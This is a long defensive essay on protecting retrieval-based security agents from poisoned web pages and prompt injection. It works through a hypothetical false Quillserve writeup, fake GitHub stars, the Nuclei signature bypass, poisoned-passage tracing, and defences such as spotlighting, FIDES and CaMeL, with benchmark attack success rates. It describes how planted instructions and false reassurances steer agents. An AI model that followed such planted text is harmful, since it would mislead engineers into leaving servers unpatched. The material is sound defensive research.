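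The researchers didn't test the code in those 1,603 repositories, so some were probably useless as warnings. The first repository for Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a popular Java framework, was empty, but a proof of concept followed on 30 March. Spring published its advisory on 31 March, and the CVE record came out on 1 April. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 4 April. An operator who admitted only vendor advisories would have had the information one day later than someone watching GitHub, and one who relied on CISA's list would have had it five days later.

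Official sources can also be wrong for much longer than that. CVE-2024-21683 was marked "rejected", which normally means people should ignore it, yet 166 GitHub users had created, starred or copied repositories about it. The flaw then turned up in a ransomware group's leaked chats, and its status changed to "published" in March 2025.

Despite these cases, a strict list may still be justified, because an agent's answer can lead a company to put off a patch, and a mistake there may do far more harm than hearing about a flaw a few days late. The harm depends on the kind of error, though. An unvetted page that warns about a nonexistent flaw wastes some of an engineer's hours, while false reassurance may lead the company to leave a server open to attack.

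An operator could therefore keep vetted and unvetted pages in separate collections. The agent could use unvetted pages for leads, but it would need a vetted source or a successful test before reporting that something is safe. Under this rule, the Spring4Shell exploit would have reached the agent on 30 March, but the agent could not have reported anything as safe based only on the stranger's sentence about a guard in Quillserve. Attackers could still flood the unvetted collection with false alarms, and a single page can mix a true warning with a false reassurance, as the stranger's does. Even so, the rule seems better than excluding every unknown author or treating them all the same as vetted sources.

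### Signed advisories

A digital signature lets software check that the holder of a particular private key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. Vendors already sign many of the advisories that would be useful to a security agent.

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is an OASIS standard for writing machine-readable security advisories. It defines several roles for organisations that distribute these files. One of them, the "trusted provider", must supply a cryptographic hash and a signature, according to Greenbone's *Understanding CSAF 2.0 Stakeholders and Roles*. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes.

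Red Hat, which sells Linux software, is one such provider. Red Hat's *CSAF VEX documents now generally available* explains that each advisory comes with separate signature and hash files, and that provider-metadata.json identifies the signing key. A collector should save that key or confirm it through another channel. If the collector accepts whatever key the site offers on each visit, someone who hijacks the site can replace the advisory, the signature and the key together.

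A CSAF advisory also lists affected products in separate fields, so the indexer doesn't have to recover version numbers from a damaged table. Its revision history and status, such as draft, interim or final, help a system distinguish superseded claims from current ones. OASIS (2026) released a draft of CSAF 2.1 for public review in February.

Software can also fetch advisories from an aggregator, which collects copies from many publishers. OASIS lets an aggregator copy files from publishers who don't meet the trusted-provider rules, so that readers can retrieve the files as if they came from a trusted provider. The index should record both the aggregator and the original publisher, because being copied by an aggregator doesn't show that a publisher is careful.

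A valid signature establishes who published a text, not whether the text is true. The stranger could create a key in a minute and sign the false writeup with it. Vendors can also be wrong, and they have their own interests. Akhoundali and colleagues describe a company that became a CVE Numbering Authority and then rejected a CVE about its own product. The record did not become public until 1 September 2025, almost exactly three years after the security firm NCC Group published its analysis of the flaw. A perfect signature check would have accepted the rejection as authentic because the company did issue it.

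### The scanner that ran unsigned commands

Signature checks can also fail outright. Nuclei is an open-source vulnerability scanner that runs templates, short files that describe how to test for a particular flaw. Some templates can run commands on the computer running the scanner, so a malicious one can do serious damage. Nuclei's developer, ProjectDiscovery, signs its official templates and puts the signature in a line of the file. The scanner removes that line, hashes the rest and checks the result against the signature.

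*Breaking the Chain*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in this process that let altered templates pass. The code that verified a template and the code that ran it read the file by different rules, so an attacker could put commands in a part of the file that the verifier left out of its calculation, and the scanner would still run them. Wiz reported the problem on 14 August 2024, and ProjectDiscovery released a fixed version, 3.3.2, on 4 September. The official record, MITRE's *Nuclei Template Signature Verification Bypass* (2024), rates its severity 7.4 out of 10.

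A retrieval pipeline could repeat this mistake, because it also reads each document with several programs. If the verifier skips part of a file and the text extractor doesn't, the index will contain unsigned text with a "verified" label. The pipeline should check the signature against the complete file, save that exact file, and extract text only from the saved copy. Red Hat's arrangement makes that check easier because the signature is in a separate file, so it can cover the whole advisory and the verifier doesn't have to remove anything first.

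### Saved copies and labels

Most writeups have no signature, so the operator has to start the record when the collector first fetches the page. The collector can save the original file along with its address, the time and a hash. On the next visit it computes the hash again, and a different result means the page has changed.

The hash of a whole web page changes often because of advertisements and visitor counts. A second hash, computed only from the extracted text, ignores most of those changes. When the second hash changes, the software can show a reviewer the old and new versions side by side and keep the new one out of the index until the reviewer approves it. This delays honest corrections, so an operator might accept signed updates from vendors immediately. Neither hash helps with a page that was false from the start, like the stranger's.

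Saved copies also show what an agent read. The much-copied React2Shell repository now has a disclaimer that its author added later, so an investigator who looked only at the current page might wonder why anyone had trusted it.

The indexer then has to attach this information to every chunk, because the system retrieves each chunk without the rest of its page. The label for the invented writeup might look like this.

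| Field | Value for the stranger's writeup |
|---|---|
| Publisher | Pseudonymous account, three weeks old |
| Date on the page | Day of the Quillserve disclosure |
| Date first seen | Two days later |
| Signature | None |
| Hash of saved copy | Matches the latest visit |
| Review | Automatic checks only |
| Derived from | Nothing; original page |

The label needs both dates because authors can put any date on a page. It also has to be stored in separate fields that the page's text can't alter, since an attacker could write "official vendor advisory" at the top of every paragraph.

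Text that a model writes from retrieved pages needs a label too. This includes summaries, notes, reports and the background sentences that some systems add to chunks. If an agent's note draws on a vendor's advisory and a stranger's writeup, the label should list both sources and give the note the lower of their two trust levels. Software can then use the labels to restrict what the agent does.

### Stars and other signs of reputation

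A list of approved sources can't cover everyone worth reading, so an operator may want to judge unknown authors by their reputation. GitHub users can star a repository to bookmark it or show approval. People can also buy stars for a repository, so the number of stars is an unreliable sign of quality, though many developers treat it as one.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. In the first, an account stars one repository and does almost nothing else. In the second, a group of at least 50 accounts stars the same ten or more repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within 30 days. It found about 1.06 million stars that fit the first pattern and 4.93 million that fit the second.

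Ordinary users sometimes behave in these ways, and fake accounts star popular projects as cover. The researchers therefore kept only repositories that had at least one month with more than 50 suspected fake stars, where suspected fakes also made up a majority of that month's stars and over 10% of the all-time total. This left 18,617 repositories. At their peak in July 2024, they made up 16.66% of all repositories that gained 50 or more stars that month.

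Hao He and colleagues call the stars "suspected" because only GitHub has the private data, such as network addresses, that could settle individual cases. But about 90% of the 18,617 repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. Many had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most were fronts for malware. About 84% were active for less than ten days, so a ten-day waiting period would have outlasted most of them.

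Fake stars attract a few real ones. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with about 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, then slightly fewer. Two months of extra attention does little for a start-up, but it is more than enough for someone whose page only has to mislead agents in the first week after a disclosure. He et al. advise against relying on star counts alone for important decisions.

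Popularity can still help defenders decide which flaws to patch first. Akhoundali and colleagues measured it by counting, for each CVE, the distinct GitHub users who had created, starred or copied an exploit repository. The best cut-off was 12 users. Of the 2,012 CVEs that reached it, 873 (43%) appeared in lists of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, compared with about 18% of all CVEs that had an exploit repository. Interest usually peaked before CISA listed a flaw, so the measure doesn't just reflect the agency's announcements. Its main weakness is that only about 2.5% of CVEs have an exploit repository.

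A high count justifies looking at a CVE sooner, but it doesn't make any particular page about it more credible. The prominent fake for React2Shell attracted attention because the flaw was important. Akhoundali and colleagues reviewed 200 repositories by hand and found very little noise, but they counted repositories with no working code as valid. VulnCheck rejects more than half of this year's GitHub exploits, partly because its test is stricter.

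The measure would also be cheap to manipulate. Star merchants usually sell at least 50 stars at a time, so the smallest purchase would push an obscure CVE well past the 12-user cut-off. An attacker with only 20 accounts could also pass it, and the fake-star study would not have detected this because it excluded repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fakes. Akhoundali and colleagues mention the risk that someone could inflate many unimportant CVEs to waste defenders' time.

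Version 5 of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a widely used estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within 30 days, now uses the count. It adds up stars, forks and watches without checking whether they come from different people. GitHub has also recently stopped showing who starred a repository, so outsiders can't count distinct users, and coordinated groups would probably be harder to find.

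### What a source weight costs

Many operators would rather lower an unknown author's ranking than exclude the author. With reciprocal rank fusion, the obvious way is to multiply the merged score by a weight w for the source:

score = w × [1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + vector rank)]

A weight of 0.5 is a severe penalty. It lowers the score of a document that ranks first in both lists from 2/61, or 0.0328, to 0.0164. A fully trusted document that ranks 61st in both lists scores 2/121, or 0.0165, so it ranks higher in the combined results.

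This happens because the constant of 60 keeps the scores close together. A document that falls from 1st to 61st in both lists loses only about half its score, so even mild weights move a document many places in the ranking.

| Weight | Score when first in both lists | Lowest rank in both lists at which a trusted document still wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0311 | 4th |
| 0.9 | 0.0295 | 7th |
| 0.8 | 0.0262 | 16th |
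| 0.5 | 0.0164 | 61st |

Suppose a new researcher publishes a correct analysis of the Quillserve flaw, and it ranks first in both lists. The retriever fills the places below it even if the other results are poor matches, perhaps with old Quillserve advisories and general guidance from trusted vendors. At a weight of 0.5, the new analysis could fall behind 60 of these. If the system passes only 20 chunks to the model, it would then leave out the only page that answers the question.

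The same weight may fail to keep out text from an unknown source. If a small collection has fewer than 20 matching chunks, they all reach the model and the weight changes only their order. The penalty therefore has the most effect in collections with plenty of trusted but irrelevant text.

A much smaller penalty is enough if the aim is only to decide between sources with nearly equal scores. In the earlier ranking example, the poisoned writeup beat the vendor's advisory by 0.0325 to 0.0320, and a weight of 0.98 would have reversed the order. An operator who wants stronger protection could leave the relevance scores alone, reserve two or three of the 20 places for unvetted sources, and limit each author to one of them. The new researcher's analysis would then still reach the model, with a label showing that nobody has vetted it. The stranger's page might reach it too, but couldn't displace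 the advisory.

### Counting sources that copy one another

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if each source had its own way of finding out. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that the guard in Quillserve exists or doesn't. Suppose also that a writeup would mention the guard 80% of the time if it existed and 20% of the time if it didn't. Each independent writeup that mentions the guard then multiplies the odds by four:

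odds after reading = odds before reading × 4ⁿ,

where n is the number of independent sources. One writeup raises the chance that the guard exists to 80%. Three writeups by people who each tested the program raise it to about 98%. If two of the three authors copied the first, n is still 1 and the chance is still 80%.

To estimate n, software can first group pages with nearly identical text, then pages that link to the same original, then pages by the same author. It can also group pages that share unusual details. If four writeups all mention a function name that appears nowhere in Quillserve's code or documentation, they probably got it from one another. The date the collector first retrieved each page suggests which came first. An agent's note belongs in the same group as the pages it summarises.

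Established sources of security data also overlap. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws includes everything on CISA's list, so a flaw on both lists may reflect a single finding. Since version 5, EPSS scores have depended partly on the stars of GitHub repositories, so a high score and a popular repository are not fully independent evidence.

The grouping will sometimes be wrong. Two researchers who test the same flaw may use the same standard terms, and software could wrongly treat them as one source. An attacker can also have a model reword a false page five times and publish the versions under five names, which the software could count as separate sources. It is safer to count all the pages as one source at first and raise the count only when a page gives its own evidence, such as a test log, a different version of the software or a link to the relevant code. Attackers can fake test logs,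 but the agent can check a link to code.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Some poisoned pages will get through, and the company will then have to find which of thousands of documents caused a wrong answer. The system's logs narrow the search to the chunks that entered the context. But removing only those may not be enough, because another poisoned document that ranked just below them can move up and cause the same error.

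*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents a tracing method, RAGOrigin, that takes this into account. Given a question and the wrong answer that a user reported, RAGOrigin ranks the passages in the collection by similarity to the question, then reruns the question with one batch of passages at a time. If the system normally gives the model five passages, the first run uses passages 1 to 5, the second uses 6 to 10, and so on. The runs stop once half of the batches tried so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. For example, if the first batch reproduces it and the second doesn't, RAGOrigin stops there and examines those ten passages.

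It then gives each passage u three scores. ES is the passage's similarity to the question according to the retriever. SC measures how well a small language model can predict the words of the question after reading the passage. GC measures how well the same model can predict the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question. After putting all three on a common scale, the method averages them:

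responsibility(u) = [ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)] / 3

Finally, RAGOrigin clusters the passages into two groups by their averages and treats the group with the higher averages as poisoned, so it doesn't need a fixed cut-off.

In the main tests, which used nine attacks on five sets of trivia questions, RAGOrigin missed at most 1% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones. The attacks succeeded 69% to 100% of the time before the flagged texts were removed and at most 1% of the time afterward. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

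RAGForensics, an earlier method from the same group, asks a language model to judge which texts are to blame. It did as well as RAGOrigin against false answers but badly against attacks that make a system refuse to answer, which still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after the clean-up because instructions in the poisoned texts had misled that model. RAGOrigin still worked against these attacks, probably because it doesn't ask a model to judge the texts. It also worked against six other attacks, including three designed by people who knew its exact method.

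In one of the extra tests, which is close to the Quillserve case, Zhang and colleagues deleted every passage that contained the correct answer, and RAGOrigin still found nearly all the poison. So RAGOrigin doesn't need a true account to compare with the false one, but it does need other passages that don't support the wrong answer.

Getting started is harder, because somebody has to notice that the answer is wrong, and for a false "not affected" that may happen only after an attack. The clustering step also produces a higher group every time, so it flags some passages even when nobody has planted anything. To screen out these cases, the researchers ask the model the question without any retrieved text. If it gives the same wrong answer, the fault lies with the model. This check recognised 97% of errors that occurred without poisoning, but it might miss an error caused by the model misreading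 an honest page after chunking had removed a warning.

An attacker can also abuse the process by reporting a correct answer as false so that the operator deletes the vendor's advisory. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person review each case. Moving flagged documents to a holding area instead of deleting them would make mistakes easy to undo.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that tries to detect poisoned text before the model answers. TRACE measures how strongly each token in the retrieved passages affects the model's tendency to begin a reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It takes the most influential tokens from each passage, excluding common words and words from the question, and looks for phrases that recur in several passages. It then repeats the measurement for each of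 those phrases and raises an alarm if influential tokens still recur.

TRACE's best published figures for detection and false alarms come from different threshold settings, so they should not be read as a single result. With loose thresholds, TRACE caught more than 90% of poisoned retrievals for nearly all of the six small models tested. With strict thresholds, false alarms fell below 10%. In a middle setting, averaged over three models, it caught 88% of poisoned retrievals and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. An alarm also tends to reveal what the attacker wanted the model to answer, which gives a reviewer a starting point.

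TRACE looks for agreement among passages, so it can raise false alarms when honest sources agree. When Chen and colleagues picked 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the right answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. The sample is small, but the problem is inherent to the method, which can't tell planted agreement from real agreement. TRACE would also probably miss the stranger's writeup, because only one page mentions the guard and even the loose setting requires a phrase to stand out in at least three of five passages. Finally, the method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which rules out most commercial models.

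Ordinary records may therefore work better than either method against a single false page about a new flaw. If the agent's report cites the chunk it relied on, and the chunk's label identifies the publisher and the saved copy, an engineer can find the source of the claim in a minute.

### Removing a document and everything derived from it

Once a reviewer confirms that a page from an unknown author is false, the operator has to delete its chunks from the keyword index and the vector index, along with any background sentences a model wrote for them. Investigators may need the saved original later, so it should go into restricted storage that no agent can search.

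The operator also has to stop the collector from fetching the page again that night. Blocking the file's hash stops exact copies, and blocking the address and the account stops edited versions in the same place. Reworded copies elsewhere will get past these blocks, but a search for the guard's invented name should find many of them.

The next step is to find the texts that agents wrote after reading the page. If every label lists its sources, software can follow the links from the writeup to the wiki note, and from the note to the second agent's report. Deleting all of these texts would sometimes destroy good work, since a report may draw on ten sources of which only one was bad. It makes more sense to withdraw the report, remove the false source and have an agent rewrite the report. Where labels are missing, the only options are to search for similar wording or to review everything written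 since the page first entered the index.

Backups need the same treatment, or restoring one will bring the page back. The operator can't delete copies that have left the company, such as those in a customer's report, so these need a correction.

Deleting the stranger's text from the index won't reverse decisions it has already influenced, such as the company's decision to postpone a patch based on the first agent's answer. If the system logged which chunks went into each answer, the operator can list every answer that used the stranger's page, rerun those questions without it, and send the new results to the people who asked.

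## Limiting what retrieved text can make an agent do

Vetting keeps many poisoned pages out of an index, but some will get in, so an operator should plan for an agent that has read one. Several designs limit what that agent can do, ranging from marks around the retrieved text to software that checks every action. The designs that block the most attacks also tend to block the most legitimate work.

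### Telling the model which text to trust

The simplest design marks retrieved text as data. Spotlighting puts delimiters around whatever a tool returns, so that the model can recognise untrusted text and avoid following instructions in it. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each tool result.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 60 open-ended tasks, such as shopping and managing code repositories, with instructions planted in the material the agents read. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 37.8% of the time. Spotlighting lowered this only to 27.6% and sandwiching to 31.2%, though neither reduced the share of tasks the agent completed. With Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded slightly more often with spotlighting than without it.

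Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's order is system, developer, user, tool, and a retrieved page arrives as a tool result, at the bottom. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a rule that narrows the set of acceptable responses one role at a time:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if some response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

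Each role's instructions narrow the set of acceptable responses, and the agent ignores a lower-ranking instruction only if it conflicts with a higher one. For example, if a page tells the agent to install a helper program and the operator has forbidden installations, the agent ignores the page's instruction. But if nobody has mentioned installations, there is no conflict and the instruction still applies, so operators need to state their limits explicitly.

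Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks containing such conflicts, while another model kept revising the conflicting messages to defeat it. They then paid 127 people to attack the original and trained versions. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original and 11.7% against the trained version, or 7.1% when a second model also checked each response. Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, but the trained model's win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. The attacks used the same kinds of task as the training, such as protecting a password, so the 11.7% figure does not estimate how often attacks would succeed against agents that read web pages.

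In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) combined marking with training. Their software gives untrusted text to the model as a separate type of message. To create training examples, they inserted an unrelated instruction into the data for an ordinary task and trained the model to prefer the answer to the real task. An earlier version of the method always put the inserted instruction at the end, and the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. The new version puts the inserted instruction at the beginning in about half of the examples.

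On AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 agent tasks, this training cut the attack success rate against Llama 3.3 70B from 14.7% to 1.9% and raised the share of tasks completed from 59.8% to 84.5%. On a web-browsing test, the share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 62.2% to 59.5%. On the harder AgentDyn tasks, attacks on the trained model succeeded 9.0% of the time.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily help it resist new ones. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on the successful attacks from two automated tools. One tool had produced 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. In the worst case, new attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 difficult tasks after training on the larger collection and on 11 after training on the smaller one. The researchers think the larger collection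 mostly repeated a few tricks in different words.

Neither marking nor ranking does much about the stranger's sentence on a guard in Quillserve, which gives no order.

### A reader that can only fill in a form

A stricter design keeps the page away from the model that chooses actions. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed it in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. A planner model receives the engineer's request and can use tools, while a separate reader model receives the page but has no tools. Software stores the page and shows the planner only a name for it, such as page_1. The planner can send the reader a question about page_1 and specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no. Even if the reader follows a planted instruction, it can't pass the wording on to the planner.

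*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that uses this pattern. FIDES ranks types of answer by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries at most one bit, a choice among eight values carries at most three, and free text has no fixed limit. An operator can let the planner act on a yes or no from an untrusted page but not on free text.

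In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text from the planner and querying it through a reader reduced this to 21. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 84% to 61% on average across the benchmark's four settings. The 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could still open a stored page and read it directly. Costa and colleagues left out fixed answer types because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, so these figures don't show how well fixed answer types work.

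### Tracking where each value came from

Data-flow tracking covers the case where the planner opens the page or passes part of it to a tool. Software labels every value as trusted or untrusted, and a value derived from others is untrusted if any of them is. A separate label lists who may read each value, and a combination of two values can be read only by people who may read both.

Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against that tool's rule. A rule for sending messages might require that the decision to send and the recipient come from trusted text, but allow the body to come from a web page. A planted instruction could then affect the wording of a message the engineer had asked for, but it couldn't trigger a new message or choose the recipient.

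With these checks enabled, no attack succeeded against FIDES, and it completed 50% of tasks on average. The same checks also stopped every attack on an ordinary agent, but that agent completed only 42% of tasks because one untrusted page in its context blocked many later actions. Some of the uncompleted tasks were ones the rules should block, such as a request to read a file and follow its instructions.

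The perfect security result depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked every field that AgentDojo's attackers could write to as untrusted, but a real operator has no list of such fields. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that labels are wrong from the start if a user pastes in untrusted text, because these systems trust whatever the user enters. An engineer would cause this error by copying a paragraph from a writeup into a request. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted. Treating that data as untrusted would be safer.

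CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, sets the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside content. It turns the user's request into a short program, which a custom interpreter runs. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks both at every tool call. Narisetty and colleagues compare this kind of separation to the fix for SQL injection, in which programmers define the structure of a database query first and insert the user's text afterwards.

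These limits make an agent less flexible. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas the planner in FIDES can open a page and then work under tighter limits. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was built to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens.

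An operator can also restrict an agent's actions without tracking the flow of data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, separates controls that track information flow from controls that apply a policy to tool use. Progent, a policy system, checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules. In AgentDyn's tests, a language model adjusts those rules as the task proceeds.

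### When a page has to change the plan

AgentDojo suits designs that plan ahead, since only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require this, and each includes a helpful instruction in outside material, such as a checkout page that tells the visitor to log in first. The results for GPT-4o were much worse on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo. Security writeups are similar to AgentDyn's tasks, because an agent often has to follow their steps to reproduce a flaw.

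| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, a plan that the agent can revise | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's two zeros arise because the tasks require an agent to change its plan, which CaMeL doesn't allow. Errors in Progent's rules accumulated until the rules blocked almost every tool the agent needed. The attacks in this test were fixed and fairly simple, so the last column may make the defences look stronger than they are. The paper by Li, Wen and colleagues shares an author with DRIFT and PIGuard, though its results don't favour either very much.

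A security team can partly avoid this drawback by giving an agent a narrow job. An agent checking whether a server is exposed collects pages, extracts claims, checks them and reports the results, so the operator can write that plan once. Searching an unfamiliar program for flaws is more like an AgentDyn task, because each discovery determines the next step.

The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much they let outside text determine the agent's actions. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, a standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. It succeeded 43.3% of the time when the request fully specified the task. An engineer who asks an agent to "do what the Quillserve writeups recommend"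 takes a larger risk than one who asks it to report whether version 4.2.5 is exploitable with default settings, and to change nothing. The second request takes no more effort and gives retrieved pages much less influence over what the agent does.

### When attackers adapt

Most defences perform better against fixed attacks than against someone who can revise an attack after it fails. The gap is especially large for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

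Ma, Li and colleagues gave their automated attacker only six rounds of revision and no access to the defence's inner workings. Against GPT-4o-mini, the attacker still raised its success rate from 0% to 28.0% with PIGuard as the defence, and from 12.6% to 33.4% with DataFilter, which removes suspected instructions from tool results. The rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4% with DRIFT, which includes a model that judges whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task.

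Designs that control actions held up better. Rewording a page can change how a model interprets it but doesn't change the page's label. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the completion of legitimate tasks the most on four of the five models. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it completed 19% of workplace messaging tasks, compared with 95% without a defence. ROPE, which requires the sensitive details of an action to come from the user, completed 86% of those tasks and let no attacks through, though some attacks succeeded with other models and tasks. ROPE and AutoDojo have the same lead author, so an independent test would be useful.

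Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent separately, with a small Qwen model. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They wrote that attack by hand from a single template, and they regard how Progent would perform against stronger, automatically optimised attacks as an open question. The evidence so far favours controls outside the model, but attackers have had much less practice against them than against filters.

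Training has also become a better defense against attackers who adapt. Zorz's article describes how researchers built PIPETTE, a system that rewards a practice attacker for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. Attackers who rewrote their attempts about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The protected small model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original.

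### What companies deploy and what OWASP advises

Google uses several of these layers together in Workspace, its suite of office software. Gavish describes fixed rules that prompt users to confirm actions, limit which tools an agent may use in sequence, and clean up web addresses, since an attacker can try to send private data out inside a link. A central policy engine holds these rules, so Google can respond to a new attack by changing a setting. Google also retrains both separate detectors and Gemini itself, which takes longer.

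Google tests a new defence by simulating attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and off. Gavish says attacks now succeed less often and Gemini is no less efficient at routine work, but gives no rates, so outsiders can't compare this arrangement with FIDES or CaMeL.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has listed prompt injection as the top threat to AI applications since 2023. Narisetty and colleagues cite its warning that a model used to screen for injections is vulnerable to injection too. A company that adds a screening model therefore still needs limits that don't depend on a model's judgement. Narisetty and colleagues also quote OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

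### The Quillserve check with these limits in place

Suppose the company rebuilds its security agent this way. The planner receives the engineer's question and a fixed list of permitted steps. Software fetches and stores the pages, and a reader without tools fills in a form for each one. The form for the stranger's writeup looks like this.

| Field | Allowed values | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses this CVE | Yes, no | Yes |
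| Default settings exploitable | Yes, no, not stated | No |
| Reason given | Built-in protection, configuration, patch, none | Built-in protection |
| Evidence offered | Test log, link to code, none | None |
| Name of the protection | Short text, hidden from the planner | Stored as name_1 |

The four visible fields allow 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations, or about six bits, which is too few to encode an instruction to send a file somewhere. The name stays hidden from the planner because an attacker could write a sentence there. Software can still search the source code of the company's version for name_1 and tell the planner only whether it found a match. The search tool has to treat the name as plain text. If software pasted the name into a shell command, the attacker could use it to run their own commands.

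The planner can then request a test on an isolated machine. Software creates a temporary copy of the server with the same version and settings, along with patched and known-vulnerable copies for comparison. It installs everything from approved sources and cuts off internet access before any code from a writeup arrives. The test machines hold no passwords or customer data and have no route to the company's network. The software deletes them when the test ends or reaches a time limit.

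The test software shouldn't rely on the page's code to report whether the attack worked, because a malicious script could print a false result. For a flaw that exposes files, the software can place a new random string on each server and check whether the attack retrieves it, much as a CTF uses a flag. Only a result code (succeeded, failed or didn't run) leaves the machine, because the rest of the output could contain planted instructions.

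The agent can fetch pages, search source code and run these tests without asking anyone, since mistakes there affect only temporary copies. A person should approve any test against the live server, any change to its settings and any message to someone outside the company. A person should also approve closing the case or postponing the patch, since the stranger wants those outcomes, though they look harmless because they change nothing on the server.

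### A valid answer can be false

The form stops a stranger's instructions from getting through, but a false claim can still pass as an allowed value. If a page falsely claims that the default settings are safe, a reader that works correctly will enter "Default settings exploitable: no". A planted instruction could also make the reader enter "no" when the page contains no such claim. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in FIDES, where text in an email could make the reader return an empty summary.

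FIDES can let a yes or no from an untrusted page influence an agent's action because one bit is too little to carry a planted instruction. This limit doesn't protect an engineer who asks a yes-or-no question, because an attacker who controls that bit controls the whole answer.

FIDES's standard checks wouldn't catch the error either, because they run before tool calls and treat replies to the user as harmless. When Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, the ones they set aside included a group that changed what an agent wrote but not what it did. That is reasonable for a study of hijacked actions, but a security agent can do serious harm just by wrongly reporting that a server is safe. Costa and colleagues note that an operator can run the checks on every step the planner takes, including its final reply, and a security team should do so.

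The earlier rule for unvetted pages could also apply to that reply, which could then supply warnings but couldn't justify a report that something is safe. If the search found no guard and the attack worked on the default settings, the agent would report the server as exposed. If Quillserve were a closed product and the test didn't run, the agent would report the guard as unconfirmed. Software would then carry out the check that verification prompting asks the model to do, so the check wouldn't depend on the model remembering it.

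Some gap remains because vetted sources and tests can be wrong too. A form can also lose information, such as an honest page's warning about an unusual setting that no field covers. An engineer should therefore be able to open the saved page and see its label beside it.

### Limits on notes and publication

An agent that can't take harmful actions itself may still leave a note that later misleads another agent. The simplest limit is that once an agent has read untrusted text, it can't write to shared memory or to skills, the instruction files that other agents load. It can still keep working notes for its own task, which software deletes when the task ends.

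That would waste useful findings, so the company might save the completed form instead of a summary. A later agent would then receive "one unvetted page claims a built-in protection", with the address and date, rather than a confident paragraph in the company's own style. The entry could also expire after a week, by which time better sources may exist.

The labels have to stay with the entry. *SPA* (2026) addresses this for agents that keep data between tasks. It makes a complete plan before any tool runs and stores results as labelled objects, which later tasks can use without showing the contents to the planner. An instruction saved during one task would then still count as untrusted in later ones. A false claim would also keep its label, but the label wouldn't correct it.

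Publishing should have a stricter rule because the company can't withdraw a text once other collectors have copied it. An agent could draft a blog post or repository comment, but the publishing account should belong to a separate system that the agent can't operate. A person can then remove planted text from the draft and check whether each claim about a protection has a source other than the page it came from.

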